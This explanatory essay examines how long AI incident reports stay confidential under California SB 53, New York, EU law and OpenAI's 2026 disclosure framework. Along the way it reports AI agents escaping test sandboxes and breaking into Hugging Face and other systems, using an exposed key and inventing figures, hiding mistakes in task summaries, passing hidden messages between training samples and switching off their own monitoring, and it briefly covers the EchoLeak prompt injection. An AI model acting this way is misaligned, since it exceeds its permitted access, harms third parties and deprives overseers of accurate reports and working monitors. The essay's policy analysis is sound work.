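# Time limits on the confidentiality of AI incident reports

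## What is kept secret about an AI incident, and how secrecy can end

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted outside the limits its developer set in a way that could have caused harm. Examples include a chatbot helping someone plan an explosives attack, and an AI agent escaping a test and breaking into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The developer usually knows far more about an incident than anyone outside, and may share what it knows in an incident report for a regulator, an industry body or the public. Regulators and industry bodies often receive these reports in confidence.

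Time-limited confidentiality is secrecy that ends at a stated date or event unless someone acts to extend it. Accident investigators, government archivists and software security researchers have used versions of it for decades. The AI incident laws of California, New York and the European Union give developers a deadline for reporting but set no date on which the public may read the reports.

The definition of "incident" determines which events enter the confidential file, and definitions vary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts both harm events and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Legal definitions tend to be narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares them and finds that the EU AI Act's definition of "serious incident" rests mainly on harm that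 has already happened. If AI resembles medicine, that definition leaves out many incidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm. Rules for ending the confidentiality of reports don't cover near misses that developers need not report, and a near miss has no victim who might talk to a journalist.

### The layers of a report

In an invented case, a developer sets an AI agent to work overnight on a programming test. The agent is supposed to have no internet access, but it discovers that a service for downloading software forwards some requests to the internet. Through that service it reaches a parcel company's server, guesses a password and copies 4,000 customer addresses. A monitoring program raises an alert at 2 a.m., and an engineer reads it at 8 a.m. and shuts the agent down.

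A report on this incident has three layers:

- The notice: that it happened and to whom. An AI agent under test at this developer entered the parcel company's server on 3 March and copied customer data.
- The factual account: what happened and why. It would cover the task, the download service that was less closed than the engineers believed, the weak password, and the six hours between the alert and the response.
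- The technical detail: the specifics that would let someone repeat it. This means the exact form of request that the service forwards, its version and settings, and the agent's commands in order.

The same files hold other information that doesn't fit neatly into any of these layers. Some of it is trade secrets, such as how the developer trains and instructs its agents, and some is personal data, including the 4,000 addresses and the name of the on-call engineer. The files also include raw logs, which record everything the agent read, wrote and did, and contain all the other kinds of information mixed together.

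Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that to find the cause of an incident, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools the agent used. They would put only part of this in the report, such as the exact model version and logs with sensitive passages redacted. The developer would keep the complete logs and give them to investigators on request. The regulator may therefore have less information than the developer, and a rule that releases the report would not release the complete logs.

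Ezell and colleagues' case study, EchoLeak, shows what tends to be made public and what tends to stay secret. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data without the user doing anything. Researchers told Microsoft, which fixed it. Ezell and colleagues write that the public advisories described what happened but left out the information that would pinpoint how and why the assistant followed the hidden instructions.

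It is hard to give a factual account of an incident without revealing technical detail. Merely saying that a download service forwarded requests would give a skilled attacker a good idea of where to look. But cutting too much can mislead readers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines how much independent evaluators working inside AI companies could publish, from nothing, to a bare statement that a review took place, to a summary, to a detailed report. It warns that the bare statement can create a false sense of security, since readers may take the review itself as a sign that all is well. A notice that an incident occurred, with no account of what happened, invites a similar mistake. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a 2026 paper on security incidents involving agents, suggests that the level of detail should depend on whether a report is for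 the public, for reproducing the failure or for a court. It also favours standard categories over narrative text, to protect privacy. Categories would work for statistics, but a reader would learn little from being told only that the parcel company suffered a "containment failure".

### The reporting clock and the publication clock

The reporting clock determines how soon the developer must tell a regulator or a victim, while the publication clock determines when the public may read the report. People often confuse the two, partly because "disclosure" can mean either.

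According to Sidhu and colleagues, developers have two to fifteen days to report an incident under the EU AI Act, depending on the harm, and fifteen days under California's SB 53, or 24 hours where someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even when a developer meets these short deadlines, the regulator can then keep the report confidential for thirty years.

Short reporting deadlines also mean that the first report contains little information, and the factual account may not exist yet on day fifteen. Under the European Commission's template, early reporting covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and the definitive root cause is left to a final report. Sidhu and colleagues propose the same sequence of initial, follow-up and final reports.

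A report can be shared beyond the regulator without being made public. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, treats passing a report to affected companies or governments and making it public as two separate features of a reporting form. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that only government receive details of how a model is built. Reports of incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. Under such a scheme, rival companies could learn from the parcel incident within weeks, while the parcel company's customers might never hear of it.

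Wei and Heim distinguish open reporting systems, confidential ones, where the receiving body knows who reported but doesn't disclose it, and anonymous ones, where only the reporter knows. In a confidential system, the body can keep the reporter's identity secret and still publish the rest of the report in full. It is easier to hide the identity of a pilot, who is one among many thousands, than that of a frontier AI developer, because there are only a handful of such developers and details of the system may identify the company.

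### Why keep it secret, and for how long

Four reasons come up again and again, and they do not age at the same rate.

Attackers could reuse the details in an incident report. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues, in a guide to incident reporting for the Effective Altruism Forum, call it dangerous to share active security or misuse threats before someone has fixed them. They add that some reports could help other developers push AI capabilities in dangerous directions, which a fix would not prevent. The danger of a copied attack fades once the weakness is fixed, though how quickly varies a lot by type of weakness. Almost all of that danger comes from the technical details.

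One reason for keeping reports secret is that reporters would otherwise stay silent. Wei and Heim found that fear of identification and reprisal is a primary reason why individuals do not report, and that the fear persists even in anonymous systems. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery, the procedure by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. The survey records only what doctors said they would do, and it concerns lawsuits more than publication. A law could allow a report to be published and still bar its use in court. Companies with a legal duty to report depend less on secrecy than volunteers do, because penalties also give them some reason to report. Where fear does deter reporting, the passage of time does not much weaken the case for secrecy, because an engineer deciding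 whether to report will look at what happened to the last engineer who did. Removing names helps more than delaying publication. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the EU's aviation rules, which combine a duty to report with mandatory removal of identifying details.

One reason for secrecy is that publishing details of an incident could disrupt the investigation. Witnesses who have read the logs in a newspaper may remember the newspaper's version, and a company that knows the investigators' theory can prepare for it. This reason applies only until the investigation ends.

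The last reason for secrecy is commercial and legal exposure. A company that shares an incident bears the embarrassment, while its competitors get most of the lesson. Charnock and colleagues note that incident reports and board minutes may become open to compelled disclosure once a developer has shared them, which makes developers reluctant to share them. Some of this exposure fades with time, because trade secrets about a model lose value when a better model replaces it, and legal liability ends when the deadline for suing passes. Keeping a report closed until that deadline would be perverse, however, because people with a claim would learn of it just after losing it. The redaction limits that Charnock and colleagues take from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, are a sensible way to narrow this reason for secrecy. Under them, a developer may remove security-sensitive, legally privileged,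 commercially sensitive or third-party confidential material, but may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable.

Personal data need separate treatment. The 4,000 addresses will still be private in ten years, so the publisher should remove them rather than wait for them to become harmless.

### Triggers, and the choices behind them

Fixed-date release means publishing the details of an incident a set number of days or years after a starting point, whether or not anyone has solved the problem. Its main advantage is that release requires no further decision. Its main weakness is that the details may still be dangerous when the date arrives. The quarterly public reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend for evaluators inside AI companies are similar, but they follow a regular schedule that isn't tied to any one incident.

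Event-triggered release means publishing a report after a specific event, such as a fix or the end of an investigation. The timing follows the reason for secrecy much more closely, but somebody must declare that the event has occurred. Under periodic review, officials re-examine confidential reports at set intervals and release those that no longer need protection. This allows for judgment, but it takes staff, and a report that the reviewers never get to usually stays confidential.

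Whichever trigger a scheme uses, its designers have to decide which date to count from. The Commission's template asks for a start date, a detection date and an end date, and Sidhu and colleagues note that "end date" could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Their own template uses the day the system returned to normal functioning. Suppose the developer in the parcel case files its final report on 10 June. If a 90-day period before publication starts with the break-in on 3 March, it ends on 1 June, nine days before there is a finished report to publish. If it starts with the final report, it ends on 8 September, and the developer can delay that date by finishing the report later.

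Whoever sets the time limit must also decide which layer of information it covers. If one date covers everything, the notice can't be published until the technical detail is, although hardly any of the reasons for secrecy apply to a sentence saying that something happened and to whom. Separate dates avoid this, but someone must then decide each time where the account ends and the technical detail begins, and the boundary is unclear.

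An extension keeps details secret past the date on which they would have come out. If the developer can extend the secrecy without outside approval or proof, the date does little to constrain it. A regulator, a court or an independent evaluator could decide instead, and could ask for proof of which details are still dangerous, to whom, and until when. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block an evaluator's findings, leaving the public with only the purpose and dates of the review. Such a clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but it would also be an extension with no time limit and no requirement for proof. Charnock and colleagues favour guarantees that developers cannot block publication.

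Confidential material may be deleted before the secrecy ends. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend a default storage period that developers extend when an incident needs more investigation. A scheme to release raw logs after five years would need an order to preserve them, issued within the first month.

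The remaining choice is whether to set an outer limit, a date by which the details must be disclosed even if the triggering event has not happened.

### "Once a fix is in place"

Ending confidentiality once the flaw is fixed seems the most reasonable event trigger. Publishing a working attack helps attackers before the fix and mostly helps everyone else afterwards. But the developer makes the fix, schedules it and usually announces it. Without an outer time limit, the developer can therefore decide when the report is published, despite having the most to lose from publication.

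If a report stays confidential until the problem is fixed, it can stay secret indefinitely even when the developer acts in good faith. In the parcel case, the developer could close the gap in the download service in an afternoon. But the problem is arguably that the agent goes looking for gaps, and fixing that would take a new round of training, which may last months and may only make the behaviour rarer. Wei and Heim observe that security incidents could be patched, whereas AI safety incidents are probabilistic and harder to address in the model itself. The report comes out this week if closing the gap counts as the fix, but it may never come out if the agent's behaviour has to be fixed too. If the developer retires the model, there is nothing left to fix, so the condition for release is never met. Failures that are harder to fix therefore stay secret longer, which is roughly the reverse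 of what the public would want.

Companies with something to lose exploit loose wording. Wei and Heim recount that when the US road safety regulator was unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, the carmakers gave confusing answers and denied that there were defects or that the issues concerned safety. One later recalled cars for those same issues. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then did not report thefts in which the thief also took the encryption key. These disputes were about whether to report at all, so the parallel with publication is not exact, but a developer arguing over the word "fix" would have the same incentive and more plausible technical excuses.

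Outsiders cannot easily check the claim either. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the detailed logs, the model's reasoning traces and the record of changes to its defences to judge whether Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak was adequate. Much of this material is supposed to be released only after the fix, so someone other than the developer would first have to see it in confidence and certify the repair.

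An outer limit on confidentiality ends the deadlock and gives the developer a reason to hurry. It will also sometimes force the disclosure of details that are still dangerous. A scheme can reduce that risk by applying a firm limit to the notice and the factual account, while letting an independent body extend secrecy for specific technical details. Each extension would last for a stated period and require evidence that the methods those details describe still work.

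## AI incident laws that set no end date: California, New York and the European Union

California's law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), sets no end date for the confidentiality of incident reports. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier" developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose models.

The incident rules are in section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. When the 24-hour deadline applies, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The same section exempts the reports from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone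 ask to see state documents. The exemption has no expiry date.

The reporting form covers only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. This is a notice and perhaps the start of a factual account. A developer that later discovers the cause may file an amended report but does not have to. The report that California can keep confidential forever may therefore be a page long and contain almost none of the technical detail that best justifies secrecy.

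Few events will produce even that page. A critical safety incident means one of the following:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

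"Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. The theft of the parcel company's 4,000 addresses falls far below that threshold. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet it either. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. California therefore has no report of these events to keep confidential, and the developer alone decides what to disclose.

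### What California's exemption permits

The exemption removes Cal OES's duty to hand over a report on request, but does not by itself forbid Cal OES from releasing one. California courts treat exemptions in the Public Records Act as permissive, as a state appeal court did in *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012). An agency that gives an exempt record to one member of the public generally loses the exemption for everyone else, so Cal OES generally could not show an old report to one researcher and withhold it from others.

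Other parts of SB 53 narrow this discretion. Cal OES must limit access to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to staff with a specific need to know. Because the clause follows a rule about risk assessments, a lawyer could argue that it covers only those. But its wording is broad enough to include incident reports, and the reporting form has a question about internal use. The agents that made news in 2026 broke out of testing environments, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). If a test counts as internal use, the need-to-know rule comes close to a ban on publishing reports of such escapes.

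Under the Act, the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies may also receive copies of incident reports, but the public is not listed as a recipient. On its web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES invites developers and members of the public to submit reports "confidentially", and a company that relied on this would object to a later release. It could sue to stop the release, as *Marken* allowed, but it would have to show that some other law, such as the protection of trade secrets, makes the record confidential. Cal OES could probably publish an old report about a model in public use after removing the trade secrets, but it is not required to do so at any point.

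The developer can still publish its own account at any time, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. Doing so carries a small legal risk that publishing nothing does not, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

### The annual summary

The public gets an annual summary instead of the reports themselves. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce this summary each year, with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that another law prohibits it from disclosing.

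The Act requires Cal OES to send this report to the Legislature and the Governor, but does not separately require it to publish the report. The report should still be easy to find, because the state's calendar of agency reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a column for its web address. The calendar lists due dates up to 2038 and gives no end date for the duty. But each report covers incidents reviewed "since the preceding report", so later reports do not have to return to what an earlier one left out. If Cal OES omits an attack method in 2027 because it is still dangerous, it does not have to include it in 2030, even if the method is harmless by then.

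Anonymisation removes most of the remaining information. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that readers will not learn which AI models pose the threats described in the summary. Aggregation works well in medicine, where thousands of reports produce meaningful rates. The first AI summary may have nothing to aggregate, because there are only a handful of developers and hardly any event has met the definition. If there were only one incident, Cal OES could hardly describe it usefully without revealing which developer was involved.

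### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the Legislature would amend it. CalMatters, citing City & State New York, reported that the amendments would substantially rewrite the Act, largely to match California's language. According to Fischer and Presta, the amended Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027, shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, and use essentially California's definition of an incident. Their comparison of the three states gives deadlines for reporting to government but none for publication.

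Access to an old report in New York or Illinois will depend on the state's public-records law and any special exemption for incident reports. New York's Freedom of Information Law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets whose release would cause a company substantial competitive injury, and information whose release would endanger the security of computer systems. These grounds have no expiry date, but they depend on the harm that release would do. That harm may shrink over the years, so someone refused a report in 2028 could reasonably ask again in 2033. Under a blanket exemption like California's, waiting would not help, because the exemption applies whether or not release would harm anyone.

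### The European Union's deadlines

The EU's AI Act sets deadlines for reporting incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or in medical devices. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines in days for these reports.

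| Type of incident | AI Act, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, most powerful general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | no separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

These are the maximum times allowed for a first report, generally counted from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. Under the Code, developers must also send the AI Office a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, so the office should receive a fuller account than California's form requires. The parcel break-in would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, but other cases are less clear. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes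 agents that wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, an incident that doesn't fit cleanly into either the breach category or the harm category.

The Next Web notes that reports under the Code go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, the national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect the confidentiality of what they learn. The protected interests include trade secrets and source code, the conduct of investigations, and public and national security. Article 55 extends this rule to incident reports on general-purpose models. Article 78, like California's exemption, has no end date, but it imposes a duty that the exemption does not. An official who published information that was still a developer's trade secret would therefore break the law.

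The duty to protect confidentiality operates within the rest of EU law, however, and EU law includes a general right to see documents.

### Could a European citizen obtain an old report?

Regulation 1049/2001 gives every EU citizen and resident the right to see documents held by the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, including documents that outsiders sent them. Suppose the developer in the parcel case reported the break-in to the AI Office, and one of the parcel company's customers in Lyon asks for the report five years later. She doesn't have to give a reason. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer, and consults the developer if it is unclear whether the report can be released. If the Commission refuses, she can ask it to reconsider, and then go to the EU's courts or complain to the European Ombudsman.

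The Commission can refuse if release would undermine public security, personal privacy, the developer's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation. A strong enough public interest in disclosure overrides the commercial and investigation grounds, but not the security and privacy grounds. If only some passages are sensitive, the Commission must release the rest. The customer might therefore get the notice and most of the factual account, but not the technical detail.

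Under Article 4(7) of the Regulation, the exceptions apply only for as long as the content of the document justifies protection, and for no more than 30 years. This is the closest any of these laws comes to time-limited confidentiality. In principle, the first limit matters much more than the 30-year cap, because a reason that held in the week after the break-in may not hold once the developer has closed the security gap and retired the model. The Commission would have to justify a refusal based on the facts at the time of the refusal.

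Documents that fall under the exceptions for privacy or commercial interests can stay closed beyond the 30-year cap if necessary, and so can "sensitive documents", a category of formally classified papers. A developer could therefore still object after 30 years that releasing the report would reveal its trade secrets. The objection would be weak if the model was long obsolete, but it would not fail automatically.

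Case law may make an early request harder than the text suggests. In *Commission v Agrofert Holding* (2012), about the file of a merger review, the EU's Court of Justice allowed the Commission to presume, without examining each document, that release would harm commercial interests and the purpose of its investigation. The presumption applied even after the review had ended, and the Court cited the carve-out for commercial interests in Article 4(7) in support. It is unclear whether the same presumption would cover AI incident files. If it did, the customer would have to show that her document fell outside it or that an overriding public interest called for release, which is hard to do for a document she hasn't read. For the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission can also cite an ongoing investigation, which the AI Office opened after judging OpenAI's report insufficient, as Fischer and Presta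 recount.

The Regulation also covers only EU institutions. Developers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, so access to those reports depends on each country's law. Even EU institutions release information only on request. The customer can ask about the parcel break-in only if she knows it happened, so her right to the factual account is of little use without a published notice.

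### The proposals of late 2026

The break-ins of 2026 prompted a round of proposals, nearly all about what governments should be told. In September Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to California's law. CalMatters reported that he wanted developers to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including hacks like the recent ones. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it two days later.

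The governor's announcement, printed in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), promises wider incident reporting and independent testing. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that independent auditors would give state regulators unredacted findings and that, after any emergency shutdown of a model, Cal OES would investigate, draw lessons and update its safety guidance. None of these accounts gives a date when the public could read an incident report. The recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts on them.

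If the Legislature adopted the wider definition and left the exemption alone, more incident reports would stay confidential permanently. The developer in the parcel case, which currently has no duty to report to California, would have to report within 48 hours, and the exemption would then cover its report indefinitely. The state would benefit from learning about the incident, but the parcel company's customers would know no more than before. Because SB 53 makes amendments optional, Cal OES could also accumulate first impressions, formed within the 48-hour deadline, that nobody has to correct unless the new law requires a final report.

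*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Scott Singer as lead writer, Ziosi and eleven other co-authors, takes the same approach to incidents. Its summary urges California to ensure that the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents, and lists the sorting of incident information among the choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. The study's guiding idea is that companies disclose evidence about their practices and public bodies verify it. Public bodies can do this entirely in confidence, but Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors also want SB 53 to generate evidence for future policy, and outside researchers can contribute little to that if they never see it.

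There is little federal law to amend. A Reuters explainer that CNA carried on 16 September 2026 found no general duty on AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. It described a pending bill that would make companies report such behaviour, including attempts to evade human oversight, and a Senate proposal that would let the Commerce Department demand evidence that companies were taking precautions. As CNA describes them, both would give the government information from companies, but neither sets a date for publishing it.

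A federal reporting law could change what Californians may see. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal rule as a substitute if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer can then comply with the federal rule instead. That rule need not require developers to report to California, and publication is not part of the test for designating it. Access to the reports would then depend on federal records law.

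An existing federal rule requires companies listed on the stock market to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. They may leave out technical details that would hamper their response. The Attorney General can delay the disclosure if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety, but at first only for 30 days at a time, and must make a new finding for each extension. Because the rule protects investors, it might never cover a break-in that didn't affect the share price. But it shows that a regulator can require parts of a report to be published while others are withheld, and can put a short limit on each extension.

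### The case for lasting secrecy, and the critics' reply

California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify any new limit on public access to official records. SB 53 therefore includes a legislative finding that incident reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Elsewhere in the Act, the Legislature calls timely reporting essential because authorities must know about emerging risks.

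There is a decent argument for a complete exemption. It is simple, and Cal OES doesn't have to decide under pressure, without much technical staff, which sentence of a report would help an attacker. It also reassures developers who might otherwise write as little as the form allows. And Cal OES cannot take back a report it should not have released, while a report withheld too long can still be released later.

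Politics also played a part. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the concessions that the bill's author made to its opponents. He limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and exempted risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reported that the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, still opposed the bill, arguing that it made developers spend time and money on "hypothetical risks". Since keeping those assessments confidential was one of the concessions made to pass the law, a release date for incident reports would probably have met the same opposition.

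Critics reply that the public gets too little in return. CalMatters noted that the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and that companies' trade-secret claims may lead to redactions even in what legislators receive. It also cited a report from a Stanford University group that tracks AI transparency, which found that only three of the 13 companies it studied regularly carried out incident reports. On that record, voluntary publication is a poor substitute for public access to the reports. According to Fischer and Presta, for example, Google waited nearly two months to disclose publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

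On duration, the critics have the stronger argument. Disclosing a report can compromise the response to an incident only while that response is under way, usually for weeks or months. Disclosure can threaten public safety for longer, but mainly through technical detail, and the exemption also covers the date and the plain statement of what happened. The Legislature's reasons support keeping part of a report confidential for a limited time, not all of it permanently, as the Act does.

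SB 53 already uses a more precise method for other documents. Developers must publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, which cover how they manage catastrophic risk, but may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Legislature could extend this method to incident reports and add a date for releasing the redacted passages. The current rule sets no such date, and developers may delete the passages after five years.

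California has also tried temporary secrecy in other fields, such as police recordings. A 2026 law on its high-speed rail project requires the project's inspector general to publish full reports but lets him temporarily withhold certain details. According to CBS News' *California Republicans dubbed it the high-speed rail "anti-transparency bill"*, critics attacked the confidentiality language, while supporters pointed to the duty to publish. The earlier law required only an annual summary of findings, though the inspector general chose to publish full reports. One 29-page report described improper travel spending, including who had approved it. If he had published only what the earlier law required, the public might have waited until the following year for a summary.

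## OpenAI's publication deadlines after the incidents of 2026

When the law sets no date for publication, the developer chooses one. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced deadlines for itself after a summer in which victims and the public repeatedly learned of its incidents late or from someone other than the company.

### The incidents, by date

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, is the best documented of these incidents. Agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and entered parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents broke in on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Staff connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI publicly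 admitted its involvement. The full technical report followed on 26 August.

OpenAI made its first disclosure one day after making the connection. That was about eight weeks after an internal team first noticed some of the agents' forbidden behaviour in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how much it mattered.

In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to public and non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI discovered the access in August, during a review of past agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face break-in. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox.

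OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI officials had known about the takeover and chosen not to disclose it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI answered that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Next Web accepts that the wiki case differs from the security breach at Hugging Face, since the wiki posts looked to OpenAI like a research finding. But OpenAI had a routine for responding to breaches and no comparable routine for publishing such findings, and it promised to write criteria for them.

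CNA adds that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages. Someone other than OpenAI was the first to publicly disclose the incidents involving Hugging Face, the wiki and RubyGems.

### The framework of 16 September

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out the new procedure and came with six incident reports. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee may flag a suspected case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what remains unknown and whether anyone outside the company was affected, and decide whether to publish.

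The teams put each case on one of three tracks:

- Ready for disclosure, for cases that need little further investigation. OpenAI aims to publish these within six business days.
- Minor investigation, for cases that need more technical review. The target is 12 business days.
- Larger investigation, for complex cases, particularly those that involve third parties. OpenAI set no time limit for these.

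Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it has finished investigating. It may also withhold details for security or legal reasons, or for responsible disclosure, the practice of letting a software maker repair a flaw before anyone publishes it. Responsible disclosure is easy to justify. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used unknown flaws in other companies' software, and publishing those flaws early would have exposed everyone who ran it. Legal reasons are harder to limit, because they could include withholding evidence from someone who might sue.

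Employees who want to disclose a case and are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

Each report is supposed to cover what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and how far it investigated. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI also promises its own interpretation, a list of open questions and the measures it is taking. The reports need not include the technical detail.

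The biggest change is in what triggers publication. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI admitting that it had often waited until it could report several incidents together, or had added them to the system card, the safety document that accompanies a newly released model. Incident reports therefore sometimes had to wait for a product launch. A launch is a poor trigger because the developer controls its date and some models never launch. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in, for example, was for internal use only.

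TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* quotes OpenAI as now saying it will publish even when it has not "fully explained or mitigated the behavior". This prevents reports from stalling while they wait for a fix. The risk is defensible for most misalignment cases, since an outsider can do little with the knowledge that a model hid its mistakes from a user. Publishing would be riskier if the report described a weakness that people could exploit in a model already on sale, and OpenAI would then need to use the security exception.

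### How long the first six reports took

Financial Express lists the date OpenAI discovered each of the six incidents. The table compares those dates with the publication date of 16 September, and shows when a 12-business-day period would have ended if OpenAI had counted from discovery.

| What the models did | Discovered | Days until publication | End of 12 business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted unrelated instructions into their own task summaries | 9 August | 38 | 25 August |
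| Used task summaries to hide mistakes from users | 9 July | 69 | 27 July |
| Used an exposed access key without permission, then invented figures | 25 May | 114 | 10 June |
| Uploaded a file to the internet in order to cite it | 25 May | 114 | 10 June |
| Exchanged messages between training samples that were meant to be separate | 25 May | 114 | 10 June |
| Shared files on public websites against instructions | 16 April | 153 | 4 May |

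OpenAI broke no promise with these delays, because it had not yet committed to publication deadlines. But the median lag was 114 days, and even the quickest report took 27 business days, more than twice the new limit for a minor investigation.

The public's wait was even longer when counted from the events themselves. According to Fried and Sabin, the uploads made for the sake of a citation happened in October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI therefore took about seven months to notice the October upload, and the public read about it roughly eleven months after it happened. Only better monitoring can shorten the delay before discovery, because a publication deadline that starts at discovery doesn't affect it.

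The messages between training samples matter most, because OpenAI's August post also describes an internal team noticing in late May that agents had left each other messages. The two accounts appear to concern the same discovery. If the 12-day limit had existed then and OpenAI had applied it, a public report would have been due on 10 June, a month before agents using a rebuilt version of the same message board broke into Hugging Face. The report might not have prevented the break-in, but to publish it, someone would have had to find out how far the behaviour had spread and get senior people to approve the text. Those senior people would then have known about the behaviour in July. A short publication deadline can therefore be useful inside the company even before the report is published.

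Gulf News and Fried and Sabin both give the limits in business days but don't say when OpenAI starts counting. It could be when the incident is discovered, when an employee flags it, or when the safety teams assign it to a track. If the count starts at assignment, a case can wait in a queue for months and still be published "within six business days". The framework would be much stronger if every report gave all three dates.

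### An early test in October

OpenAI applied this procedure to two incidents the following month, in which agents doing internal coding jobs switched off alerts from a system that monitors for misaligned behaviour, or removed the monitoring from the code they were working on. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that the incidents happened on 3 and 6 October, and that OpenAI detected each on the day it happened and published both on 20 October. Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them* gives the same incident dates.

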